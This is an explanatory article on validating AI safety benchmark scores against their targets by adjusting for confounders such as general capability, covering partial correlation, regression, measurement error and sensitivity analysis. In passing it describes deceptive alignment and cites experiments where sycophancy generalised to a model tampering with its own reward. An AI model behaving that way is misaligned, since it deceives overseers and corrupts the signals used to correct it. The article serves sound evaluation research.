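# Validating proxy measures of AI safety properties by controlling for confounders

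## Proxies, targets and confounders

Developers, regulators and outside evaluators judge the safety of AI systems mostly by numerical measures, such as the share of harmful requests a language model refuses, its accuracy on questions about social bias, or the honesty rating a second model gives its answers. Each measure is a proxy for a target property, such as harmlessness or honesty, that nobody can observe directly. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it varies with its target. Validating it means checking that the two vary together, and that they don't do so merely because a third factor, called a confounder, influences both.

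Suppose a developer releases four models, each larger than the last, and each scores higher than its predecessor on a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule). The larger models may be safer, but they are also better at reading questions and following instructions, which raises scores on nearly any written test. The safety scores alone are not enough to separate these two explanations. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word for presenting capability gains as safety gains, which a developer could do in good faith, and gives the example of a larger model that its maker advertises as safety progress. Ren and colleagues also collected verbal arguments for and against treating particular safety properties as distinct from general skill. They found plausible arguments on both sides and had difficulty predicting from them which benchmarks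 would be independent of capability, so the relationship has to be measured.

### The causal vocabulary

A *proxy* is a quantity that evaluators measure in place of a property they cannot measure directly. The *target* is the property the proxy should track or, in practice, the best independent measurement of it. For the four models, the benchmark score is the proxy and safe conduct in use is the target.

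A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the proxy and the target and so makes them correlate without a direct link. General skill, for example, affects both a model's score on a safety benchmark and how safely it acts. A more skilled model answers more trick questions correctly and makes fewer careless mistakes when it edits a user's files. Scores and safe conduct therefore rise together across models, even if the benchmark carries no more information about safety than a mathematics exam would.

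A confounded proxy can still predict its target as long as the confounder drives both. It fails when someone compares two models of equal skill or trains a model to do well on the benchmark itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats both benchmark scores and training rewards as proxies of this kind, whose mismatch with the target may become apparent only under selection or optimisation.

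A *mediator* is a variable on the causal path between two others. In the path safety training → recognising that a request is harmful → refusing it, recognition is the mediator. An evaluator who adjusts for recognition when measuring how safety training affects refusals removes part of that effect and may conclude that the training did little.

A *collider* is a variable that two others influence, as in general skill → decision to release ← safety score. Adjusting for a collider, or selecting on it, can create a correlation between unrelated variables. Suppose skill and safety scores are unrelated among all the models a company trains, and the company releases only those that are outstanding on at least one of the two. A released model with ordinary skill must then have an outstanding safety score, so skill and safety will be negatively correlated among the released models.

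Correlations alone do not show which of these roles a variable plays, so the analyst has to decide from a causal account. Such accounts differ most on general capability. More capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, as Ren and colleagues note, but could do more harm if misused. Whether to control for capability also depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether larger models have fewer accidents, capability is a mediator, because larger models become safer by being more capable, and controlling for it would remove a real effect. If the question is whether a new safety technique achieved anything beyond what a larger model would have achieved anyway, capability is a confounder and has to be controlled for.

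### What validating a proxy requires

Validating a proxy measure starts with a claim about what its score is for. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, follow the measurement theorist Michael Kane in holding that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. They examined a common use, in which a developer picks a model for an agent (a system that acts through software tools) by comparing candidates on a single safety number.

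In R-Judge, one of their four benchmarks, a model labels 571 stored records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid output scored below that, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A higher F1 therefore does not show that a model is better at judging risk. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the safe and the unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, the expected score for random guessing.

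Validation also needs an independent measurement of the target, even if only on a small sample, such as expert verdicts on a few hundred answers, incident logs, or models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. Independence is a matter of degree. Much of this reasoning comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which places reliability and validity on one continuum. Agreement between two attempts to measure a trait counts as reliability when the methods are nearly identical and as validity when they are very different. Agreement between two multiple-choice tests of bias therefore falls toward the reliability end.

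Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence. *Convergent* evidence shows that a measure agrees with other measures of the same property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical skill, a model above average on one should be above average on the other. *Discriminant* evidence shows that the measure differs from measures of other properties. Psychologists had long discarded tests that agreed too little with other tests of the same property, but Campbell and Fiske insisted that a test can also fail by agreeing too much with tests of other properties.

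A classic example is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. Each correlated more strongly with the subtest of the same type in a test of mental alertness, at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. These correlations gave no evidence that the test measured a social intelligence separate from mental alertness.

Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one matrix. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that people's scores vary systematically with both. In one early data set, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates for courtesy and for honesty correlated at 0.74, while peer ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The comparison suggests that much of the 0.74 comes from the act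 of rating, so the ratings alone are weak evidence that courteous children are honest.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared how they rank the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often produced rankings that agreed only weakly. BBQ, a bias benchmark, consists of questions about people from different social groups, some of which can't be answered from the passage provided, so the right answer is to say so. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. This is awkward because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

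Weak agreement is harder to interpret. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated in this way, so a new one can usually be compared only with others that may be no better. Desai and colleagues therefore compared each benchmark with a group of others, and they accept that two benchmarks may disagree because they rest on different, equally defensible ideas of what bias is. Passing the discriminant test by having a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A random number generator would also have a low correlation with capability.

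### Three levels at which confounding arises

What can act as a confounder depends on what the analyst compares.

In a comparison across models, as in the opening case, each data point is one model, and the confounder researchers usually suspect is general capability. They represent it by a *capability score*, one number per model that summarises the model's results on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks correlate with this score. The *panel* is the set of models used to compute a correlation.

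When a proxy is compared with its target across responses, each data point is one answer, and the likely confounders are the answer's length and correctness. A judge that prefers long answers will rate them higher regardless of content. If long answers also tend to include more of the caveats that make an answer honest, ratings will correlate with honesty partly because of length. Correctness can similarly confound a *probe*, a simple classifier or direction that researchers apply to a model's internal activations to measure a property. If every honest statement in the training data is true and every dishonest one is false, the probe may learn to detect truth instead of honesty, and it will then classify an honest mistake as dishonest.

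Length is at least easy to check. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, checked it in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In the open-ended version, sycophantic and independent answers had almost the same average length (a standardised difference of −0.010), so average length did not separate them.

Across prompts, the suspected confounder is format. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions twice, once with answer options and once without, and compared the share of safe or correct answers.

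| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format even changed which model ranked first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led with answer options, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6; without them, Opus led, at 75.0% against 60.0%. A fixed extraction rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the differences mix the effect of the format with that of the scoring. Gringras acknowledges this and attributes the gaps to the whole procedure, not to the models' underlying safety. Desai and colleagues found the same problem when comparing benchmarks. In some cases, those that shared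 a score format or task structure correlated more strongly than those that shared a concept, which Campbell and Fiske would have called method variance.

Controlling for confounders at one level does not control for those at other levels. Comparing only answers from a single model holds capability fixed but does not control for length. Giving every model the same format also does not fully control for format, because format affects some models more than others. Removing the options raised GPT-5.2's sycophancy result by 2.9 points and Opus's by 32.9.

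### From the score to the harm

Even a score free of all these influences may be only distantly related to what happens to users. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Benchmark designers first turn an abstract idea such as harmlessness into scenarios or prompts, then reduce the model's replies to a number. Confounders can enter at either step. Comparing the number with experts' judgments of the same replies tests only the second step, because the experts see only the situations that the designers chose.

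Those situations are mostly narrow. In 68% of the benchmarks (143 of 210), the model answers a single prompt with no conversation history, whereas people often misuse a model or come to depend on it over many turns. Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of a binary outcome, such as pass or fail, which doesn't measure how bad a failure is. They observe that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. They coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as indicative, though single-turn benchmarks would still be the majority even if a fair number were miscoded.

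A calculation by Yu and colleagues illustrates the gap between refusal rates on test prompts and the frequency of unsafe replies in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had similar refusal rates for test prompts about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%). Yu and colleagues weighted the failures by how often each kind of request appears in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The estimated frequency of an unsafe reply was roughly 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content. This estimate relies on the unvalidated assumption that the model fails on real requests as often as on test prompts.

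Gringras also distinguishes *proxy safety properties* from *consequential* ones. The proxy properties are bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), which are comparatively well understood and have established benchmarks. The consequential properties, which could lead to catastrophe, are whether a model gives real help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether it can mount cyberattacks, and whether it is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well to hide different aims. A sycophancy score is thus a proxy for sycophancy, which people may in turn treat as a sign of something worse.

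That second reading has little support. Gringras cites experiments in which sycophantic behaviour generalised to more serious forms of gaming a task, including a model tampering with its own reward. But he grants that his benchmark tests agreement with a user's opinions, which may not be the same kind of sycophancy. He did not run his comparison on consequential properties, partly because doing so could reveal new methods of attack. Instead, he argues from the easier cases that if scores for bias and truthfulness shift with the answer format, evaluators have no good reason to assume that scores for scheming do not. That seems a good reason to check, but not a basis for estimating the size or direction of any shift.

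## How partialling out a confounder works

If an evaluator suspects that general capability drives both a safety score and the behavior it should predict, they can subtract capability's contribution from each and check whether what remains is still correlated. Statisticians call this *partialling out*. The simplest version requires a safety score (the proxy), a measurement of the behavior (the target) and a capability score for each model in the panel.

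1. Regress the proxy on the confounder. The evaluator fits the straight line that predicts proxy scores from capability scores with the smallest sum of squared errors, then subtracts each model's predicted score from its actual one. A model that scores 82 where the line predicts 75 has a residual of +7.
2. Regress the target on the confounder in the same way and keep those residuals too.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

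The result is the partial correlation. If it is clearly positive, models that score higher on the benchmark than their capability predicts also tend to behave more safely than their capability predicts. If it is near zero, the benchmark adds little information about safety beyond the capability score.

### The formula and an example

With a single confounder, three ordinary correlations are enough to compute the result. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the formula, written here with P for the proxy, T for the target and C for the confounder:

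$$r_{PT \cdot C} = \frac{r_{PT} - r_{PC}\, r_{TC}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{PC}^2}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{TC}^2}}$$

Suppose the proxy and the target correlate at 0.60, the proxy and capability at 0.80, and the target and capability at 0.70. If capability were their only link, the proxy and target would correlate at 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, which is 0.04 less than the observed 0.60. Capability accounts for 64% of the variance in the proxy and 49% in the target, leaving residual variances of 0.36 and 0.51. Dividing 0.04 by (√0.36 × √0.51) ≈ 0.428 gives a partial correlation of about 0.09.

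The division magnifies small differences. In the table, the two correlations with capability stay at 0.80 and 0.70 and only the raw correlation changes.

| Raw proxy-target correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.14 |
| 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 |

Raising the raw correlation by 0.10 raises the partial correlation by 0.23, so ordinary sampling error can change whether a proxy seems useful. The first row shows a sign reversal, known as Simpson's paradox. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) works through the same three correlations and finds that the reversal is not paradoxical, because the raw and adjusted correlations describe different relationships.

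The formula is also undefined when a variable doesn't vary. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses partial correlation to check whether language models are better at judging answers to questions they can solve themselves, controlling for whether the judged answer was correct. Most of the partial correlations are below 0.3. For Mistral Medium 3, the value on a set of mathematics problems is exactly 0, because the model solved every problem. A correlation with a constant is zero divided by zero, so the 0 is a convention and isn't evidence that solving and judging are unrelated.

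### Why multiple regression gives the same answer

Many researchers skip the residuals and run one multiple regression of the target on the proxy and the confounder. The coefficient on the proxy is the expected difference in the target between two models one unit apart on the proxy and equal in capability. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, this coefficient equals the slope from regressing the target's residuals on the proxy's residuals. Statisticians have known the result since Udny Yule's 1907 work, as Ding (2020) notes in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*.

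The proof is short. Centre all the variables on zero and write the multiple regression as T = aP + bC + e. In a least-squares fit, the error e is uncorrelated with both P and C. Now split the proxy into the part that capability predicts, which is a multiple of C, and the residual P̃. The equation becomes

$$T = a\tilde{P} + (\text{a multiple of } C) + e$$

P̃ is uncorrelated with C because it is the residual from regressing P on C. It is also uncorrelated with e because it is a linear combination of P and C, which are both uncorrelated with e. The covariance of T with P̃ is therefore a times the variance of P̃, so a is the slope of T on P̃. Replacing T with its own residual subtracts a multiple of C, which is uncorrelated with P̃, so the slope stays the same.

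In the example, with every variable scaled to a variance of 1, the residual method gives a slope of 0.04 ÷ 0.36 = 0.11. Multiple regression gives the same slope. Its coefficients, a on the proxy and b on capability, satisfy a + 0.80b = 0.60 and 0.80a + b = 0.70, so a = 0.11 and b = 0.61. Without capability in the regression, the slope on the proxy would be 0.60.

O'Reilly's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Regression* demonstrates the equivalence on simulated bank data. Banks give more credit to customers they consider safe, so a regression without controls suggests that an extra $1,000 of credit lowers the default rate by 2.4 percentage points. Adding wages and two credit scores to the regression changes the estimate to an increase of 0.3 points. Residualising first and then regressing gives the same coefficient to every printed digit.

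*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this slope requires residualising the predictor but not the outcome. A partial correlation requires residualising both. If the evaluator in the example residualised only the predictor, the correlation would be 0.07 instead of 0.09.

Standard errors computed from the residuals alone are too small, because the software doesn't account for the slopes that the evaluator estimated to produce them and so uses too many degrees of freedom. Applying Ding's correction to a panel of 20 models shows that the usual standard error is about 3% too small with one confounder and about 18% too small with six. Running the full multiple regression avoids the problem.

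The theorem is algebraic, so it holds for any data, including data where adjusting makes no sense. People often describe the coefficient as the effect of the proxy "holding capability constant", but *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against taking such phrases too seriously, because linear algebra cannot hold anything constant. Nobody has changed a model's safety score while keeping its capability fixed. Capability belongs in the regression only if it is a confounder, not a mediator or a collider. If the capability score measures capability with error, some of the confounding stays in the residuals.

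### How much the proxy adds

R-squared is the proportion of the target's variance that a regression accounts for. *Incremental R-squared* is how much that proportion rises when the evaluator adds the proxy to a regression that contains only the confounder.

In the example, capability alone accounts for 49.0% of the variance in the target, and capability and the proxy together account for 49.4%. Adding the proxy therefore explains only 0.4 percentage points more, although the proxy alone accounts for 36%. Dividing this increment by the 51% that capability leaves unexplained gives 0.0087, the square of the partial correlation. A developer who already knows a model's capability score would hardly improve a forecast of its conduct by running this benchmark.

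The F-test is the standard test of whether an increment could be due to chance. It compares the fall in squared error with the error that remains. With 20 models, F is 0.15 in this example, and significance at the 5% level requires an F above about 4.5.

Some evaluators might prefer to publish the residuals themselves as a "capability-adjusted" safety score. Chaibub Neto (2020) shows in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* that this removes too much when the target influences the proxy, as it normally does in measurement. Because safer models are then also more capable on average, removing everything that capability predicts also removes some of the safety signal. With a correlation of 0.70 between target and confounder, the covariance between the adjusted score and the target is only 51% of what the direct effect alone would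 produce. Regressing the proxy on both the target and the confounder recovers the full direct effect, because the target's coefficient is this covariance divided by the variance of the target's residuals, which is reduced by the same proportion. Chaibub Neto's alternative is to fit this regression and subtract only the confounder's part from the proxy. Fitting it requires measurements of the target, which evaluators usually lack.

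### Curved relationships and ranks

Linear residualising assumes that the expected proxy and target scores each change by a fixed amount per point of capability. Benchmark scores often break this assumption. They may stay near zero until models reach some level of skill, then climb quickly and flatten near 100%.

Suppose five models have capability scores of 1 to 5. The proxy is the square of capability (1, 4, 9, 16, 25) and the target is its cube (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), so both depend only on capability. Fitting the proxy to capability with the best straight line leaves residuals of 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. The target's residuals have nearly the same U shape, and the partial correlation is 0.99. An evaluator who looked only at this number would wrongly conclude that the proxy measures something beyond capability very well.

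One remedy is to transform a variable before residualising, as O'Reilly does by taking the square root of credit limits. This takes trial and error, and an analyst who tries several transformations may choose the one that gives the result they want. Another remedy is to replace every score with its rank and apply the three steps to the ranks. In the five-model example, all three variables become 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the residuals are all zero, and the false correlation disappears.

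Ranks also suit small or skewed panels, where one model far ahead of the others can determine the slope of a fitted line. Ranking limits that model's influence by placing it only one rank above the next. Wang and colleagues used a rank version in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, giving tied models the average of the ranks they share. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between models. They also correct for curvature only approximately, since a noisy relationship that always rises may not be a straight line in ranks.

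Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also used ranks to examine whether pairs of models that write differently make fewer of the same mistakes. They measured how differently two models write by how little one model's text helps a compression program shorten the other's, and they adjusted for the pair's capability. They chose ranks to allow for any relation with capability that consistently rises or consistently falls. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the adjusted association was −0.148 (95% interval −0.245 to −0.050), so pairs that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer mistakes.

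### Flexible regression with cross-fitting

When there are many confounders, or their effects are nonlinear and interact, an evaluator can replace the straight lines with a machine-learning method such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The first two steps stay broadly the same. The evaluator predicts the proxy and the target separately from the confounders and keeps the residuals.

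However, a flexible method can memorise the data. If its training data included a model's score, its prediction will be too close to that score, and the residual will be too small. *Double machine learning* prevents this by cross-fitting. The evaluator divides the data into, say, five parts, trains both predictors on four of them and computes residuals for the fifth. The evaluator repeats this for each part, so that every observation has residuals from predictors that were not trained on it. The evaluator then regresses the target's residuals on the proxy's.

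The "double" refers to the two predictions. If only one side were residualised, any error in that prediction would directly bias the estimate. When both are residualised, the bias is roughly the product of the two errors, so two errors of 0.1 standard deviations produce a bias of about 0.01. The method therefore works with mediocre predictors, provided neither is very bad.

Double machine learning with forests needs far more data than fitting a straight line does. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that linear partialling out works well when there are few predictors relative to the number of observations, and a forest in effect has a great many. The usual theory requires each prediction error to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size, which is 0.1 for 10,000 answers and 0.47 for 20 models. With five-fold cross-fitting on 20 models, each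 forest would have to learn the shape of the capability relationship from 16 points, and its estimate could change noticeably with a different random split. Double machine learning is therefore realistic for comparisons across thousands of responses or prompts, but rarely for comparisons across models. Even with unlimited data, it adjusts only for measured confounders.

### Confounders that are groups

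Some confounders are categories, such as the developer that trained a model or the prompt being answered. The evaluator can give each group its own intercept in the regression, an adjustment called *group fixed effects*. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, this is equivalent to subtracting each group's mean from the scores in that group.

Suppose developer A's three models score 50, 60 and 70 on the proxy and 60, 63 and 60 on the target, while developer B's three models score 70, 80 and 90 on the proxy and 80, 83 and 80 on the target. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.77. If the evaluator subtracts each developer's mean scores from its models' scores, both developers' proxy scores become −10, 0 and 10, both developers' target scores become −1, 2 and −1, and the correlation falls to zero. The original correlation came entirely from the difference between the developers, so the proxy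 doesn't help an evaluator choose among models from the same developer.

Fixed effects remove everything that the members of a group share, including influences nobody thought to measure. When a group consists of answers to the same prompt, this includes the prompt's topic, difficulty and wording. But fixed effects also remove any real differences between groups, and a group with one member contributes nothing, because subtracting the group's mean from its only score leaves zero. This would apply to three of the nine developers in Wang and colleagues' full panel of 22 models, which have only one model each.

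Groups do not count equally either. Ding shows that when the predictor is a yes-or-no condition, the fixed-effects coefficient is a weighted average of the differences within the groups. A group's weight depends on its size and on how evenly the condition divides it. For example, an evaluator might compare prompts with and without answer options across several topics. A topic where half the prompts have options gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and an equally large topic where a tenth have them gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the options make a bigger difference in some topics than in others, the coefficient will be pulled towards the difference in the evenly divided topics, whether or not those are the ones that matter for safety.

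### Testing the result by shuffling

A permutation test needs fewer assumptions than textbook significance tests, which rely on assumptions about the distribution of errors that are hard to check in a small panel. The evaluator randomly shuffles the target's residuals among the models, recomputes their correlation with the proxy's residuals, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the original's. The agent-safety audit used 99,999 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.00001.

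Shuffling the residuals rather than the raw target scores matters because the aim is to check whether the proxy and target are related after controlling for capability. Shuffling the raw scores would also break the link between the target and capability, so the result would be compared with a case where capability has no bearing on safe conduct.

The test treats the models as interchangeable apart from their capability, which is often doubtful. Two models from one developer may share training data and safety methods, so a panel of 20 can contain less independent information than its size suggests. Tieman and Markou had a more extreme version of this problem, because their 38 models form 703 pairs and every model appears in 37 of them. Sampling the pairs as if they were independent would have risked intervals that were much too narrow, so for each benchmark they repeatedly drew random samples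 of models and recalculated the association each time. After they adjusted for both capability and similarity of meaning, the association was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the 95% interval excluded zero on only four.

### A validity threshold of 0.25

A recent proposal for testing dangerous capabilities uses a validity standard that leaves out confounders. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators measure *harmful capability uplift*, the amount that an AI model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Uplift is people's performance on a task with the model divided by their performance with only ordinary tools, such as web search. An uplift of 5 means that people do five times as well with the model.

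Running such experiments on dangerous tasks would be unethical, so evaluators have to use harmless proxy tasks. For example, designing a protocol to synthesise a benign protein could serve as a proxy for planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating the proxies by measuring uplift on both tasks in several such pairs and correlating the results. They recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, based on behavioural-science standards for predictive validity.

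A confounder alone can make a proxy meet that standard. Suppose some feature of the task pairs correlates at 0.5 with uplift on the proxy tasks and at 0.5 with uplift on the target tasks. If the two uplifts have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The proxy then passes even though it has no direct relation to its target, and the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

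The need for specialist knowledge could be such a feature. When both tasks in a pair require a lot of it, people without the model do badly on both. Each ratio then has a small denominator, so both uplifts tend to be large. With a confounder of this strength, the raw correlation would have to reach 0.44 for the partial correlation to reach 0.25.

A proxy can predict its target even if specialist knowledge accounts for all of the correlation between them, but evaluators could then rate the tasks for specialist knowledge instead of running the experiment. The prediction would also fail if something changed only the target. For example, a safeguard that makes a model refuse to help acquire dangerous materials, but not to help with a benign protein, would reduce uplift on the target and leave the proxy result unchanged.

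The main text of the proposal has a stricter criterion, an R-squared above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and a confounder would need to correlate at about 0.71 with each uplift to produce it. Vaccaro and colleagues do not reconcile the two thresholds, though they describe the validation scheme as an example whose details still need empirical work. The stricter threshold is preferable, but a confounder could still produce a passing result without any direct relation between the uplifts.

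Adjusting for task features would add little work, because the scheme already has experts rate every task on 18 dimensions, including complexity and required expertise. But few experiments exist. A raw correlation of 0.25 becomes statistically distinguishable from zero at about 62 task pairs, and adjusting for all 18 ratings would require more. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, most of which found no significant uplift or did not report their sample size. For now, evaluators could adjust for one or two ratings chosen in advance, most obviously required expertise.

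## Why an adjusted correlation can still mislead

The residual procedure gives the right answer only if the evaluator has picked the right confounder, measured it without error and collected independent data on the real target. Evaluations of AI models rarely meet all three conditions. If any one fails, a worthless proxy can look good after adjustment, or a good proxy can look worthless.

### Error in the capability score

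In the earlier example, capability correlates at 0.80 with a safety benchmark and at 0.70 with safe conduct, so the benchmark and safe conduct correlate at 0.56 if they have no other connection. Adjusting for capability itself should reduce this correlation to zero. But evaluators can only adjust for a capability score built from a few benchmarks, and that score also varies with prompt wording, the choice of benchmarks and luck. Suppose the score's reliability is 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance across the panel comes from capability and 30% is error.

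Random error of this size multiplies every correlation with the score by √0.7, or about 0.84. The benchmark's correlation with capability falls from 0.80 to 0.669, and that of safe conduct falls from 0.70 to 0.586. The 0.56 doesn't change, because the capability score plays no part in it. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.669 \times 0.586}{\sqrt{1 - 0.669^2}\,\sqrt{1 - 0.586^2}} = \frac{0.168}{0.602} \approx 0.28$$

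An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the benchmark measures something about safety beyond capability. Even a reliability of 0.9 would leave a partial correlation of 0.12.

Adding models to the panel makes the error more convincing, because it reduces the random scatter around 0.28 without moving the estimate towards zero. At the 5% significance level, an evaluator would find a significant partial correlation about 21% of the time with 20 models, 49% with 50, 80% with 100 and 98% with 200.

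*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how common this mistake is likely to be in the social sciences. Its opening example simulates 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both depend on the temperature. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the false association remained after controlling for the heat ratings 92% of the time.

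They also calculated false positive rates for studies of different sizes. In each case, the confounder accounts for the whole relation between predictor and outcome, and the predictor and the confounder are measured with equal reliability.

| Sample size | Confounder's correlation with predictor and with outcome | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
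| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Every rate should be 5%. The bottom rows are furthest from it, even though their correlations are the weakest, because large samples make small biases statistically significant. This matters when evaluators compare thousands of responses, since they might expect that much data to prevent false findings.

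The false positive rate is usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Very noisy measurements correlate with almost nothing, so the test rarely detects any effect, real or spurious. When measurements are very reliable, adjusting for the confounder removes the confounding. At moderate reliability, the correlations are strong enough to detect, but the adjustment is too weak to remove them.

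Measurement error can also make one property look like two. Two noisy measurements of a single property can each predict an outcome after adjustment for the other, because each contains information about the property that the other has lost to error. If two bias benchmarks each predict discriminatory conduct in this way, a researcher who infers that they measure different aspects of bias may therefore be wrong. Westfall and Yarkoni put the false positive rate for this inference above 65% with 300 observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 between the property and the outcome.

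The reliability of a capability score also depends on which models are compared. If reliability is 0.9 across a wide range of models, true variance is nine times error variance. Suppose the evaluator keeps only the leading models, and their true capabilities have half the standard deviation. True variance then falls to a quarter while error variance stays the same, so reliability drops to 0.69. Restricting a comparison to models of similar capability is a sensible way to limit confounding, but it makes statistical adjustment for the remaining differences less trustworthy.

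### Modelling the error

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend *structural equation models*, which estimate relations among the underlying properties rather than among the measured scores. The analyst models each score as a true value plus an error, lets the true values correlate, and estimates how the target depends on them. If several benchmarks measure capability, how closely their scores agree indicates how much error each contains.

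They tested the method on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Psychologists consider three of the traits, including extraversion, essentially identical across the two questionnaires. The two versions of each trait often appeared to predict the same behaviour independently in ordinary regressions, but almost never in the structural equation models.

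With only one capability score, the analyst has to assume its reliability. In the three-variable example, the model amounts to dividing each correlation with the score by the square root of the assumed reliability before calculating the partial correlation. Assuming the correct reliability of 0.7 gives a partial correlation of zero, while assuming 0.8 gives 0.14 and assuming 0.6 gives −0.28. Since a small mistake can reverse the sign, Westfall and Yarkoni advise repeating the analysis over a range of reliabilities and reporting where the conclusion changes. In their data, a trait called honesty-humility predicted illegal drug use beyond the other traits only if the questionnaires had reliabilities of at least about 0.78, which is above the estimated average of 0.74.

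Correcting for the error also takes a lot of data. The next table gives the approximate sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real partial correlation when the confounding is strong.

| True partial correlation | Confounder measured perfectly | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

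A panel of 20 to 50 models is smaller than every figure in the table. For comparisons across models, the correction is therefore more useful for showing that a result is fragile than for establishing a new one.

In *Problems with “incremental validity”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with the diagnosis and endorsed modeling the underlying properties. But he thought structural equation models often make things worse, because researchers use them to try to separate influences that can't be separated with the available data. Yarkoni replied that he had also disliked these models until he realized that his objection was to how people use them, and that a Bayesian model with the same structure would work equally well. Both expect that a realistic model of the error will often show that the data are insufficient to answer the question, which seems right for a small panel.

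### Confounders nobody measured

Researchers usually suspect capability as the confounder, but there may be others. For example, the amount of safety training a model received could separately raise its benchmark score and improve its conduct, and few developers publish that amount. No test on the observed data can establish that the regression includes every confounder. Researchers can use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

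Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, express that strength with two shares of variance, known as partial R-squared values. Let R²_P be the share of the proxy's variance, after adjustment for capability, that the missing confounder explains. Let R²_T be the share it explains of the target's variance after adjustment for both capability and the proxy. Leaving the confounder out of the regression then shifts the slope on the proxy by

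$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_T \, R^2_P}{1 - R^2_P}} \times \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}$$

From this they derive a *robustness value*, the share that a confounder would have to explain of both the proxy and the target to bring the estimate to zero. If r is the partial correlation and f² = r² ÷ (1 − r²), the robustness value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

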